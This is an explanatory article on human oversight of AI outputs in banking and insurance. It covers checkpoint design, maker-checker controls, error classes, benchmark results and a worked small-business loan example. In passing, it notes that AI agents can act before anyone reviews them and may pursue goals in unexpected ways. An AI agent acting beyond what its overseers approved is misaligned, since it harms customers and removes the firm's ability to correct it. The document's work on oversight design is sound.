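# Human review of AI outputs in high-stakes financial decisions: checkpoints, reviewer expertise and staffing

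## From an AI output to a financial decision

Human review of AI outputs means that a person checks what an artificial intelligence system has produced before a firm lends, pays, invests or reports based on it. Banks, insurers, asset managers and company finance departments use these systems to score loan applicants, extract figures from accounts, write credit memos and flag suspicious payments. A growing number also let software do parts of the work on its own. More than 85% of the large banks under European supervision already use AI in some form, according to a European Central Bank (ECB) speech from February 2026. People in finance have always checked each other's work, but checking is now a larger share of the total, because AI can produce in minutes a draft that once took a day, while reading it carefully takes about as long as before.

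Four steps lead from an AI system to the movement of money, and they are easily confused. An *output* is whatever the system produces before anyone acts on it: a score, a memo, a figure, a financial model, or a proposed action. A *recommendation* is an output that favours one course, such as "approve at 9%". A *decision* commits the firm. The firm may give the authority to make it to a credit officer, a committee, or an automated rule. *Execution* carries out the decision. Correcting an error found before the decision takes some working time, but after execution someone has to recover the money.

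| Business | Typical AI output | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Credit score, draft memo | Grant or refuse the loan, and on what terms | Pay out the loan or send the refusal |
| Insurance claims | Damage estimate, fraud flag | Pay, reduce or reject the claim | Transfer the money |
| Investment advice | Customer profile, proposed portfolio | Adopt the portfolio | Place the trades |
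| Loan-loss allowances | Updated credit scores and collateral values | Set the allowance | Enter it in the accounts |
| Payments | Fraud score, proposed blocking rule | Release or hold the payment, adopt the rule | Settle the payment |

### Scoring models, generative AI and agents

A scoring model turns facts about an applicant or a transaction into a number. Developers fit it to past cases whose outcome they know, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, and the model then estimates how likely a new case is to have the same outcome. A cut-off converts the number into a recommendation or, where the firm allows it, directly into a decision. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13 European banks relied mainly on decision trees, which sort cases by a sequence of simple questions, for both credit and fraud. The banks used neural networks, which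 are harder to interpret, mostly for fraud. None let a model keep learning by itself once in use, so an applicant's score at these banks changes only when the facts change or someone updates the model.

Generative AI produces new content, usually text, in response to a prompt. It commonly uses a large language model, which builds sentences from patterns in its training text and writes just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation draft from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes a medium-sized regional bank that built an assistant for small-business lending. The assistant extracts data from financial documents and writes the credit narrative. It cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes.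 Its data extraction was a little over 80% accurate, and the bank's credit approvers rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material, which is good for a first draft but poor for a finished memo.

An AI agent uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. It might open a loan file, query a credit bureau, fill in a form and submit it. Estimates of how many firms use agents vary with the wording. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found 52% of finance firms adopting them, but 29% were still running pilots. The trade site CIO Dive reported a Cloud Security Alliance figure of 62% for firms that had deployed agents, nearly all with some autonomy. An agent can carry out its output immediately, so the action a reviewer would want to examine may already have happened. The Financial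 Stability Board's June draft suggested that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". The Board dropped that idea from its final guidance in October, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), and warned instead that agents do not reason as people do and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways.

### How close AI works to the decision

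In lending, human involvement depends largely on the size of the loan. The 13 European banks told their supervisors that AI supports human credit decisions except on small retail loans. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) is inconsistent about how often the banks automate those, with "sometimes" on one slide and "often" on another. None of the banks used generative AI for credit scoring itself, citing development time, cost and trustworthiness. That is compatible with the regional bank's memo-writing assistant, because writing the case around a score is different from producing the score. Human involvement also depends on the type of lender. Conference slides from GLC Europe contrast traditional banks, where credit committees take days or weeks, with online lenders that decide in minutes and often involve people only when a case is escalated to someone with more expertise or authority.

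Insurers are moving from fixed rules to AI in handling claims and spotting fraud, but the Financial Stability Board uses health insurance claims as its example of decisions where a person might approve every case, because accuracy there matters more than speed. In investment advice, an AI output can lead much more directly to a trade. Robo-advisers (automated advice services) use AI to profile the customer, plan the portfolio and rebalance it by buying and selling. In professional trading, the Board saw little evidence of generative AI acting with full autonomy, though firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare the instructions for execution.

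Payments leave the least time for human review. Fraud models at the European banks run in real time and raise alerts, which investigators then follow up. Every bank kept some human involvement, but it could come afterwards, for instance when a customer complained. Human review comes earlier at one large international bank in the Board's draft. Its agent looks for new fraud patterns and proposes detection rules, and fraud analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules.

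The division between AI assistance and human decision is clearest in loan-loss allowances, the sums that banks set aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. A US accounting rule, CECL (Current Expected Credit Losses), requires these allowances. *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, 2026) cites accounting advisers who said that banks use AI to refresh borrowers' credit scores, update the value of collateral, check whether a mortgaged property is up for sale and match terms across loan documents. People still set the allowance because, according to Gabe Nachand of the accounting firm Baker Tilly, auditors and regulators need to know which factors went into the estimate, how those factors became a reserve figure, and why one loan differs from the next, all with documentation that they can verify. Systems that change as they take in new data are another reason for caution, and Nachand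 expected regulators to want a long side-by-side comparison with existing methods before fully trusting an AI estimate.

This account relies on statements from a few advisers. Nachand had not seen a bank correct its financial statements because of bad data tied to an AI loss model. That is mildly reassuring, but it would be stronger evidence if many banks used such models. Human approval of the allowance also does not protect it from errors in the underlying AI work. If the system overstates the value of a warehouse, the person who sets the reserve starts from an inflated figure.

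The best sector-wide count of automated decisions comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which found that 75% of firms were using AI. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that 2% of the uses in the survey were fully autonomous and more than half involved some automated decision-making. The survey predates most deployment of AI agents, and the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* says the regulators are updating it.

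### What makes a decision high-stakes

A high-stakes decision is one where an error would be expensive, would be hard to reverse, or would seriously affect a customer, an investor or the firm. Errors that spread quickly make each of these worse because they reach more accounts before anybody notices. The Financial Stability Board distinguishes an AI use's *materiality*, which is its importance to the firm's viability, critical operations and legal obligations, from its *risk*, which is its capacity to harm the firm or its customers. An agent with a minor clerical task has low materiality, but its risk is high if it can access sensitive data.

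Suppose a model wrongly refuses a $3,000 loan to a self-employed plumber whose van has broken down. The bank loses a few hundred dollars of interest and can reverse the refusal the next week, but by then the plumber may have lost a month's contracts, which the reversal would not restore. The decision is high-stakes because of its effect on the plumber, and a measure based on the effect on the bank would miss this. In the UK survey, according to The Stack, one reason for rating a use "low materiality" is that it applies to a limited number of customers, which doesn't show how badly each of them could be affected.

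This standard leaves room for ordinary automated lending, because not every refusal of consumer credit is high-stakes. A customer who is refused a slightly higher card limit has not suffered a serious effect, though somebody has to judge where serious effects begin. Calling a decision high-stakes also doesn't determine how best to protect the applicant. For small loans, a quick and genuine appeal may protect applicants better than a hurried glance at every file.

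The opposite case is a faulty fee rule that overcharges 60,000 accounts by $2 a month. Each customer loses little and refunds are simple, so each charge is trivial on its own. But the firm is wrongly taking $120,000 a month, and after half a year it owes customers $720,000 and must explain the error to its regulator. The high-stakes decision here is whether to release the rule. The law firm Burges Salmon highlights a warning in the Cambridge survey that errors become harder to detect, and may spread, as decision-making becomes more automated. By this reasoning, the international bank with the fraud agent is right to have its analysts examine the rules, since it processes millions of payments a day.

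### Controls older than AI, and forms of oversight

Under a *maker-checker* control, one person prepares an entry or payment and a different person must approve it before it takes effect. *Dual authorisation*, or the four-eyes principle, requires two people to approve an action. With human staff, the two controls often amount to the same thing, because the maker's submission counts as the first approval. When AI is the maker, approval by one human checker formally satisfies the maker-checker rule but not dual authorisation, because only one person has seen the payment. For agents that execute transactions, the Financial Stability Board's draft lists requiring human approval or dual authorisation above a set value, and denying agents access to payment systems so that a person has to carry out the final step.

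Responsibility for these controls usually follows the *three lines of defence*. The first line is the business itself. A lending team, for example, owns the risk of its loans and does the daily checking. The second line is independent risk control and compliance, which sets standards and challenges the business. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other two do their jobs. A *checkpoint* is a point where an output must pass a stated test before the process continues, and it is normally part of the first line. *Validation*, which means testing a model or system as a whole before and during use, is typically second-line work. Singh and colleagues thought the second and third lines at the 13 banks might need further development for AI.

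The common forms of human oversight differ in when a person can act:

- *Human-in-the-loop*: a person must approve each output or action before it takes effect.
- *Human-on-the-loop*: the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in.
- *Human-in-command*: people decide how much autonomy the system has and set its limits, without following each case.
- *Stop switch* (or kill switch): a person can halt the system or reduce what it may do.
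- *Customer appeal* (or contestability): the person affected can challenge the result and obtain redress.

Firms use these labels loosely. At some of the 13 banks, "human in the loop" meant only that someone would explain a credit decision if the customer asked, which is less than an appeal. European Banking Authority officials quoted in Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* want at least some human-on-the-loop oversight even in highly automated work such as identity checks. They also want human checks at many points in a chain of AI processes, not only at the end. In its final guidance, the Financial Stability Board asks firms to set risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) notes that the guidance's 12 practices are voluntary; binding duties come from national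 and European law.

### A bank with 4,000 memos a month

In this example, a bank uses AI to draft its small-business loan memos, and a reviewer examines each memo before the bank decides on the loan. The bank and all its numbers are invented, but the volume is plausible. One insurer in the Board's draft now uses AI to draft preliminary underwriting assessments and receives about 4,000 requests for them a month.

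| Invented assumption | Value | Result over a month |
|---|---|---|
| Memos drafted | 4,000 | |
| Memos with a material error | 5% | 200, leaving 3,800 sound |
| Average cost of an uncaught error | $5,000 | $1,000,000 if nobody reviews |
| Time per review | 30 minutes | 2,000 hours to review every memo |
| Cost per review | $40 | $160,000 to review every memo |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 70% | 140 caught, 60 missed |
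| Sound memos that reviewers wrongly change | 2%, at $500 each | 76 memos, $38,000 |

A *material error* is one large enough to change the decision or its terms. For example, if the accounts show yearly cash flow of $120,000 but the memo lists $210,000, the bank may lend more than the business can repay. A misspelt street name is not material. The 70% is the reviewers' *detection rate*, the share of material errors that the check catches. Each of the 76 sound memos that a reviewer wrongly changes is a *false alarm*, which also costs money because a good borrower waits, gets worse terms or goes to another lender.

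The $5,000 is an average, and the individual losses are probably uneven. Most borrowers repay whatever the memo contained, so most uncaught errors would cost the bank little or nothing, while a few would cost it most of a loan. The 5% is also not comparable with the regional bank's extraction accuracy of just over 80%, because that figure measures data pulled from documents, while the 5% is the share of memos with a mistake that would change what the bank does.

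## The errors a check has to catch

Each month, the hypothetical bank's reviewers receive 200 memos that contain a material error. Reviewers can find some of these errors with only the borrower's accounts and a calculator. Finding others requires knowing the borrower's industry, and some can be found only by comparing several memos.

| Class | What it takes to find the error | Example in a loan memo |
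|---|---|---|
| *Traceable error* | A source document or arithmetic | The memo lists a cash flow of $210,000, but the accounts show $120,000 |
| *Judgment error* | Knowledge of the business, the market or the type of loan | The memo expects a bakery to grow 20% next year because it did so last year, when a rival closed |
| *Pattern error* | Comparison across many memos or over time | The memos recommend higher rates in one neighbourhood than for equally sound borrowers elsewhere |

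The same wrong number can result from different classes of error. If the 20% came from the wrong column of a spreadsheet, a reviewer can find the mistake by tracing the number to its source. If the AI chose 20% because last year looked good, every figure matches its source, and someone has to ask whether last year was typical.

### Traceable errors

Marcelo Farr, William Johnson, Ariel Markelevich and Alexis Montecinos measured how often AI misreads company accounts. Lugo (2026), in *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*, reports that they used 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023. They asked a large language model for 26 accounting figures, such as total assets, and gave it the reports as plain text, as HTML (the format of web pages) and as XBRL, in which companies attach a machine-readable tag to each figure. The overall error rates below are from Lugo, and the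 breakdown is from Markelevich (2025).

| Format | All figures wrong | Wrong in main statements | Wrong in notes | Scale errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 18.24% | 16.99% | 29.19% | 8.16% |
| HTML | 15.75% | 14.70% | 28.45% | 5.81% |
| XBRL | 9.19% | 9.46% | 7.37% | 0.11% |

A scale error is a misread magnitude, such as reporting $120 when a table headed "in thousands" shows 120. XBRL amounts are in full dollars, so there is no heading to miss. Excluding scale errors, the error rate is about 10% for plain text and HTML and 9% for XBRL. Most of the benefit of tagging therefore came from removing a mistake that people notice fairly easily, since a yearly cash flow of $120 is obviously too low for a bakery. The model rarely invented numbers (under 2%). More often it took a real number from the wrong line, which is harder to notice because the number looks plausible.

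The errors clustered in the reports of large companies and of companies with many business segments or countries of operation. In plain text and HTML, they were nearly twice as common in the notes to the accounts as in the main statements. In XBRL, they were slightly less common in the notes.

Small businesses don't file XBRL, so the bank in the example would work from scans and tax returns, which are closer to plain text. At an 18% error rate, a memo with ten figures would contain nearly two wrong ones on average. But a corner shop's accounts are simpler than a multinational's, and many wrong figures would not change the loan. Newer models may also do better, although when the researchers reran the test with a newer version of Google's Gemini, it made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML.

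Much of the difficulty seems to be finding the right figure. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models on professional tasks, made 1,960 claims by editing sentences from US annual reports. It gave language models each claim with the relevant excerpt and asked whether the excerpt supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it. The models classified 99.2% to 100% of the claims correctly.

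An invented loan term takes longer to check than a wrong figure. The reviewer can confirm a cash flow by opening one page, but if the memo mentions a personal guarantee from the bakery's owner, the reviewer has to search the whole file to establish that none exists. Models are much less dependable with long loan contracts than with short excerpts. On Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026), a test of understanding credit agreements, the best score on 12 August was 73.19%, by Claude Opus 5. Vals AI has since retired the test because scores had stopped rising. They might have stalled at that level because of flaws in the questions as well as the models' limits.

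A spreadsheet formula can refer to the right cells and still give a wrong result if one of those cells holds a wrong input. For this reason, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 89% of the formula checks but only 64% of the numerical ones when it built workbooks from scratch for Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026). The benchmark's tasks would each take an expert at least five hours, and include building a workbook that values a company. The model led on 20 October with an overall score of 76.67%. It scored 87% on summaries of supplied data, where an error stays in one place, and 70% on company valuations based on expected future cash, where one wrong input affects a long chain of calculations.

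### Judgment errors

Suppose the bakery has a yearly cash flow of $120,000 and would owe $110,000 a year on the loan, while the bank requires cash flow of at least 1.25 times the payments. The bakery's cash flow is 1.09 times the payments, so it fails the test. The memo assumes 20% growth, which raises cash flow to $144,000, or 1.31 times the payments, and recommends approval. The arithmetic is correct and the bakery did grow 20% last year, but that growth came from a rival closing, which is a one-time gain. Another memo might leave out that a single café chain buys 60% of the bread, or compare the bakery's profit margin with that of industrial bread makers.

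A risk missing from a credit memo is hard to spot because nothing in the text points to it. When Vals AI tested how well models coach a simulated household through a money problem, about 95% of the checklist items the models failed were for advice they left out or gave only in part. Household coaching differs from credit analysis, but a reviewer who checks only what the memo contains would miss omissions like these.

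A model writing a memo can also copy someone else's judgment. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, tested whether models copy analysts' opinions, using 8,868 analysts' reports on companies. The first sentence of each report rated the company bullish, neutral or bearish. Models gave their own ratings after reading the reports with the analyst's rating intact, removed or replaced with a false one. GPT-5's rating matched the analyst's in 94.6% of cases when the analyst's rating was intact and in 87.4% when it was removed. The second figure is high partly because the rest of the report still contains the analyst's arguments.

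The false ratings are better evidence of copying. With the rating removed, GPT-5's answer differed from the analyst's rating in 12.6% of cases. If the false ratings had had no effect, GPT-5 would have matched at most about 12.6% of them, but it matched 33.5%. One false sentence therefore changed its answer in at least about a fifth of the reports. GPT-4 was more susceptible and matched 48.8% of the false ratings.

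It is less clear whether the copying did harm. Judged by later stock returns, both the analysts and the models were right about a third of the time. Always answering "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time, because 40% of the stocks fell into that category. Hu and Zhao's test is good evidence that the models of 2024 and 2025 relied on opinions in their input, but weak evidence of how well they judge companies. In the bank, if a loan officer's note calls the bakery "a strong client" and the memo repeats that view, the credit committee may mistake it for a second, independent opinion.

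Experts can disagree about whether an answer contains a judgment error. A sample question in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), a test based on company filings, is whether the health insurer Centene had to pay its policyholders a rebate. A model answered that Centene owed rebates on particular state plans but none as a company overall. It lost marks for not simply stating that Centene owed none, but a careful credit officer might have preferred its answer.

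Professional analysts still outscored AI on complete research reports in a test called Deep FinResearch Bench, 2.84 to 2.31 on a four-point quality scale. The comparison comes from *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), an August guide by the software vendor AllMind, so it predates the newest models.

### Pattern errors

*Bias* is a systematic difference in treatment that borrowers' finances do not justify. Suppose two bakeries with the same cash flow, credit history and collateral apply for the same loan. One memo recommends 9% and the other 9.5%, each with a sensible explanation, and either would pass review. The bank finds the bias only when it compares several hundred similar loans and sees that borrowers in one neighbourhood regularly pay half a point more.

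*Drift* means a system becomes less accurate as its data or the conditions around it change. If the tax office redesigns a form and the AI starts misreading it, faulty memos might rise from 5% of the total (200 a month) to 8% (320 a month). A reviewer who reads 15 memos a day would then see an average of 1.2 faulty ones a day instead of 0.75, an increase that is hard to notice without keeping count.

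An AI system can also make the same debatable choice every time. Suppose it always bases cash flow on the average of the past three years. That is defensible for one bakery, but across 4,000 memos it overstates the cash flow of every shrinking business. Twenty human analysts would probably make different choices, and some of their errors would cancel out.

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, measured how uniform such choices are. In an earlier project, 164 human research teams tested the same six hypotheses on the same 720 million trades in futures on a European share index. One hypothesis was that the market's efficiency had not changed over time. Huang and colleagues gave the task to AI agents running GPT-5.2 and recorded the choices in each analysis, such as whether to trim extreme values and whether to use daily, monthly or yearly data. The efficiency hypothesis allowed 1,440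 combinations of choices.

The agents used very few of them. On efficiency, they all chose the same statistical model, which only 36% of the human teams used. None adjusted for extreme values, although about a third of the human teams did. The researchers then recomputed every result from the recorded choices. The middle half of the AI estimates spanned 3.5 percentage points, compared with 28.2 for the human teams. The median AI estimate was a yearly rise of 3.5%, while the median human estimate was a yearly fall of 4.8%.

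The reported results were closer together, with medians of -0.2% for the agents and -1.1% for the teams. On two of the six questions, the AI results were more spread out than the human ones. The uniformity is therefore clearer in the agents' choices than in their final numbers. It was sometimes an improvement, since the agents almost always avoided a method some human teams used, scaling up average daily percentage changes to a yearly figure, which biases the result downward. All the models tested came from OpenAI, so another company's models might consistently make different choices.

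Such uniformity is dangerous for a bank because a second run of the same model looks like confirmation. If the AI always averages three years, it will do so again when asked to repeat the analysis.

Tests on past cases can overstate how well a model will perform. The working paper *Caution Ahead* attributes much of AI's strong performance on accounting and finance tasks to artefacts of the models. One is *look-ahead bias*, which arises when a model's training text covers the period it is supposed to predict. If the bank tests its memo assistant on loans from 2019, the training text may already include which restaurant chains closed in 2020. The assistant will then seem better at spotting risk than it will be with next month's applicants.

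### Average scores and repeated tries

Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on 16 November on the overall index of Vals AI (2026), which combines several kinds of professional work. Gemini 4 Neon followed within weeks and took the lead on Vals AI's finance index with 68.32%. The two models' scores are almost equal on two of the three individual finance tests and far apart on the third.

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
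|---|---|---|
| Analysts' questions on company filings (Finance Agent v2.1) | 69.47% | 68.56% |
| Building financial models in Excel (version 1.1) | 77.38% | 76.46% |
| Tax work (Tax Agent Bench) | 32.09% | 54.89% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also from November, scored 76.03% on the Excel test. These scores depend heavily on how the tester awards marks, so they are not error rates for finished work. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.59% on Finance Agent v2 and 67.85% on version 2.1, for which Vals AI revised the questions and replaced the AI models that grade the answers. Comparing June's scores with November's would therefore overstate progress.

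In the June results for version 2, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.86%, under a scoring system that gives partial credit but no marks if an essential fact is wrong. When an answer had to be right in every detail, no model reached 46%. The best scores were above 70% for retrieving and summarising information but no higher than 23% for building financial models and for comparing the prices paid in past takeovers. The overall figure is therefore of little use to a bank that uses AI for both kinds of work.

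An average also doesn't show whether a model fails at random or always on the same cases. Suppose two memo assistants each get 95% of memos right. One always fails on the same 5%, perhaps those for seasonal businesses, while the other has a 5% chance of failing on any memo. If the bank runs every memo five times, the first assistant gets 95% of the memos right all five times, but the second does so for only 77% (0.95^5). Repeating the work would often expose the second assistant's errors, because its answers would differ, but it would never expose the first's. Vals AI ran each model three times on Finance Agent v2 and published the mean, which doesn't distinguish random failures from consistent ones.

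A post from XBRL International, the organisation behind the format, describes an AI giving five different results when asked the same question about rising revenue several times. The model guessed which revenue tag to use, because the filings use several and the question did not specify one.

### Errors that reached boards and clients

Most of the available figures on AI errors that get past a firm's checks come from companies that sell a remedy. Workiva, which sells financial reporting software, surveyed 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives. In its *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), 26% of executives said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached outsiders or board members. According to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*, 84% of the executives were at least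 somewhat confident in AI output in annual reports without human review, compared with 76% of practitioners, who are probably closer to the work.

Macabacus reported a much higher number in a September 2026 press release, in which 62% of financial services professionals said an AI-generated error had reached a client. Macabacus sells software that helps bankers build and check financial models. It surveyed its own users and did not disclose in the release how many replied.

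Neither survey measures how often AI errors escape, because both count people who know of an error, not the errors themselves. The finance chief of the invented bank, which misses 60 material errors a month, would answer "yes" once, as would the finance chief of a firm that had let through a single wrong footnote. Firms that audit their AI thoroughly are more likely to discover an escaped error, so a careful firm may look worse than a careless one. The two vendors also asked different people different questions, so the gap between 26% and 62% doesn't show that errors are more common in client work than in company reporting.

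*Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) described the 26% as errors that audits had caught before they got out, but Workiva stated the opposite. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate, but 26% also say errors* lists similar surveys from Schellman, OneStream and Parseur, but these firms also sell related services. In Schellman's survey, 65% of respondents reported AI incidents or near misses over two years, so the figure includes errors that someone caught in time. To measure its own escape rate, a firm would have to re-examine a random sample of the outputs its reviewers had already approved.

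## Where to place checkpoints, and what each one tests

A checkpoint tests a single memo, whereas validation tests the whole system that writes the memos. To validate the system before launch, the bank might have the AI draft memos for 500 old loan files and compare them with what the files contain. Monitoring tracks results while the system runs, for instance by counting how many memos reviewers send back each week. If validation finds that 95% of memos are free of material errors, the bank can decide whether to use the assistant, but it won't know which 200 of next month's 4,000 memos will be wrong. Reviewers look for those memos at the checkpoints, and monitoring would show if the number rose from 200 to 320.

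Certavixx Technologies, a small firm with a commercial interest in AI controls, says in its *Response to Consultation* on the Financial Stability Board's June draft that the industry's most common confusion is presenting monitoring dashboards as validation. Few complaints on a dashboard would be weak evidence that the bank's memos are sound, because a borrower who received too large a loan has no reason to complain.

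Validation can also end in a decision not to use the AI. The Financial Stability Board describes a large bank that expected a new machine-learning model to outperform the conventional model in its trading business. In tests, the new model did not consistently do better, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the conventional one.

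### One loan memo from start to finish

Suppose the bakery applies for a $440,000 loan over five years at 9%, with payments of about $110,000 a year. The table lists ten steps that protect this decision. Three of these steps, approving the use, sampling outcomes and stopping the system, concern many memos at once, so they are not strictly checkpoints, but the other steps depend on them.

| Step | What enters | Who or what applies the test | If the test fails | Record | Errors it can catch |
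|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the use | Proposal and validation results | Risk control and the head of lending | No launch, or a narrower use | Permitted uses and limits | Mainly pattern |
| Input check | Borrower's documents | Program, with a clerk for exceptions | Ask the borrower for the right documents | List of files and dates | Traceable |
| Recalculation and reconciliation | Figures in the draft | Program | Return the draft to the AI | Both values and the difference | Traceable |
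| Source tracing | Figures and claims with page references | Program, then a junior analyst | Correct or delete the claim | Link from each claim to its page | Traceable |
| Second method | The same borrower's data | Separate formula or model | Flag the memo for the reviewer | Both results | Judgment, some pattern |
| Human review | Corrected memo and flags | Credit analyst | Change the terms or escalate | Changes and reasons | Judgment |
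| Approval | Reviewed memo | Manager with authority for the amount | Refuse or refer upwards | Name, date and memo version | Judgment |
| Last check | Contract and payment instruction | Program and payments clerk | Hold the payment | Result of the comparison | Traceable |
| Sampling of outcomes | Past memos, decisions and repayments | Team that took no part in them | Correct the cases, tighten earlier steps | Errors by type | All, especially pattern |
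| Stop and reverse | Alarm, complaint or sample result | Named manager | Cut off the system's access | Time of the stop, loans affected | None, but it limits the damage |

Before the AI drafts anything, the bank decides which memos it may draft. The bank might allow memos for loans of up to $500,000 but exclude start-ups, whose memos would be mostly forecasts that nobody can trace to a document. The bank also sets the pass marks for validation before seeing the results. The Financial Stability Board generally prefers setting them in advance but concedes that this may be harder for agents. MSP Advisory objected that advance limits matter most for agents, comparing them to a trading desk, which doesn't get wider limits if it can't state the ones it has.

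An approval covers only the system the bank tested. Certavixx Technologies therefore wants a new assessment after events such as a new model version from the vendor or a new group of customers. A fixed yearly review could come months after an update changed how the system behaves, and would waste effort on systems that had not changed.

When the bakery applies, a program checks that the file contains complete tax returns for the past three years and that they all carry the same tax number. One return belongs to the owner's other business, a café, so the bank asks for the right one. Later checks could easily miss this mistake, because every figure taken from the café's return would match its source.

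The AI then drafts a memo with a yearly cash flow of $210,000, or 1.91 times the payments. A program adds up the memo's figures for profit ($75,000), depreciation ($25,000) and interest ($20,000). It gets $120,000, which doesn't match the memo's cash flow, so it returns the draft. The program needs a tolerance, or it would return many sound memos over rounding differences of a dollar.

Recalculation finds only contradictions within the memo. If the AI had misread the profit as $165,000, the components would have added up to $210,000 and the draft would have passed. Reconciliation, which compares a figure with a separate record, could still expose the error if the deposits in the bakery's bank account were too small to support that profit.

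The second draft has the right cash flow but also mentions a personal guarantee from the owner. The bank requires a page reference for every figure and claim, and the guarantee has none. A junior analyst asks the loan officer, who knows of no guarantee, and deletes the claim. Because of the rule, nobody has to search the whole file. According to the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025), banks have built customer-service chatbots that cite the document and paragraph behind each answer. References can also be wrong, so the cited page has to be checked. A program can confirm that a number appears there, but a person may have to judge whether the passage supports the claim.

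The draft now projects cash flow of 1.31 times the payments by assuming 20% growth. The bank checks this with a simple formula based on the bakery's average cash flow over three years, $105,000, or 0.95 times the payments. The formula may be wrong, since an average understates a growing business, but the gap is large enough to flag the memo. The Financial Stability Board considers such comparisons most helpful when the alternative uses different data or methods, so a second run of the same AI would not qualify.

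A statistical model that predicts defaults could also serve as the second method. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a prototype that gives a human reviewer the predicted risk, the relevant lending policy and database query results as separate items, each traceable to its source. Tiwari used 1.3 million loans from the lending platform Lending Club and tested the prototype on loans from 2018, later than any in the training data. The raw default probabilities were off by an average of 29 percentage points. Calibration, which adjusts predictions to match actual default rates, reduced this to 6 points. Without calibration, the model would often have disagreed with sound memos.

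Even after calibration, the model was only moderately good at distinguishing borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid. Given one of each, it assigned the higher risk to the defaulter 71% of the time. A score from a model like this can be a reason to look more closely at the bakery, but it isn't enough to decide the case.

The flag leads the reviewer to check the growth assumption. Last year's growth came from a rival's closure, so the reviewer removes the assumption. This lowers the cash flow to 1.09 times the payments, below the required 1.25. The reviewer recommends $380,000 instead. Payments would then be about $95,000 a year, and the bakery would narrowly pass.

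A credit manager with authority for loans of up to $500,000 approves the smaller amount. The manager decides whether the bank should take this risk, without repeating the review. The limit should apply to everything the bakery owes the bank. Otherwise, staff could split a $900,000 loan into two $450,000 loans to stay below it. The memo has already gone through three versions, so the bank also records which one the manager approved.

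The payment instruction still lists $440,000, copied from the first draft. A program compares the instruction with the approval and holds the payment because the amount is $60,000 too high. The program also checks the account number and any conditions of the loan, such as insurance for the ovens.

Some months later, a separate team re-examines a random sample of past memos. It finds that 30 of the 40 memos with a growth forecast simply extended last year's growth, a pattern nobody could have seen from the bakery's memo alone. The sample has to include refusals, because the bank's default figures don't include sound borrowers it turned away. The bank can also monitor how approval and refusal rates vary between channels, a practice of lending teams that Morgan (2025) describes in *How banks can avoid the dangers of AI slop*. If the website refused bakeries far more often than the branches did,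 the bank would have a reason to look at individual files.

After this finding, a named manager needs the power to stop the assistant, and staff need to be able to write memos without it. The Financial Stability Board also describes a gradual stop, in which work passes back from the system to people. It suggests keeping earlier versions of prompts so that a firm can return to them, but warns that this may be difficult or impossible with some AI systems. The vendor may also control the settings. To correct loans it has already made, the bank needs a list of every memo the faulty version drafted, so it must have recorded the version used for each memo.

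### Why the order matters

Automatic checks should come before human review, partly because they are cheap. Suppose they cost 50 cents a memo, or $2,000 a month, and find 80 of the 200 material errors. Reviewers would avoid spending 40 hours on drafts that would have gone back anyway. If reviewers still caught 70% of the remaining 120 errors, the bank would miss 36 a month instead of 60.

The real gain would probably be smaller, because the automatic checks remove the errors that are easiest to find. In the worst case, the reviewers would have caught all 80 of those errors themselves, but only 60 of the other 120. The bank would then still miss 60 errors a month, and the automatic checks would only save time.

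The order also affects what the reviewer questions. With a cash flow of $210,000, the bakery could easily afford its payments without any growth, so a reviewer would have little reason to question the growth forecast. That forecast becomes decisive only after the program corrects the cash flow. When a correction changes a key figure, the new draft should therefore go through the automatic checks again and then to a person.

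A check after payment can't replace one before it, even if the later check finds every error. If the bank takes a month to discover the extra $60,000, the bakery may already have spent it on an oven, and the bank has to negotiate to get it back.

Human review after the bank acts can be enough when the action is easy to undo. If the bank blocks a genuine card payment, it can usually release it within minutes, although the delay may still cause the customer problems. If it lets a fraudulent transfer through, it may never recover the money. A bank can therefore reasonably let software block payments immediately and have people review the blocks afterwards, while requiring more evidence before it releases a large suspicious transfer.

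### Approving fraud rules instead of payments

The Financial Stability Board's draft describes an unnamed international bank whose analysts approve fraud rules proposed by an AI agent. The bank is almost certainly the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which announced such a system in April with the same figures (CommBank, 2026). It processes more than 20 million payments a day. Checking each one for only ten seconds would take nearly 7,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

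CommBank doesn't describe how the analysts test a proposed rule, but an obvious method is to replay it on past payments. Suppose a rule blocks first-time purchases above $500 from online electronics shops at night, and would have stopped 2,000 payments last month. If 300 of those were fraudulent, the rule would also have refused 1,700 genuine purchases.

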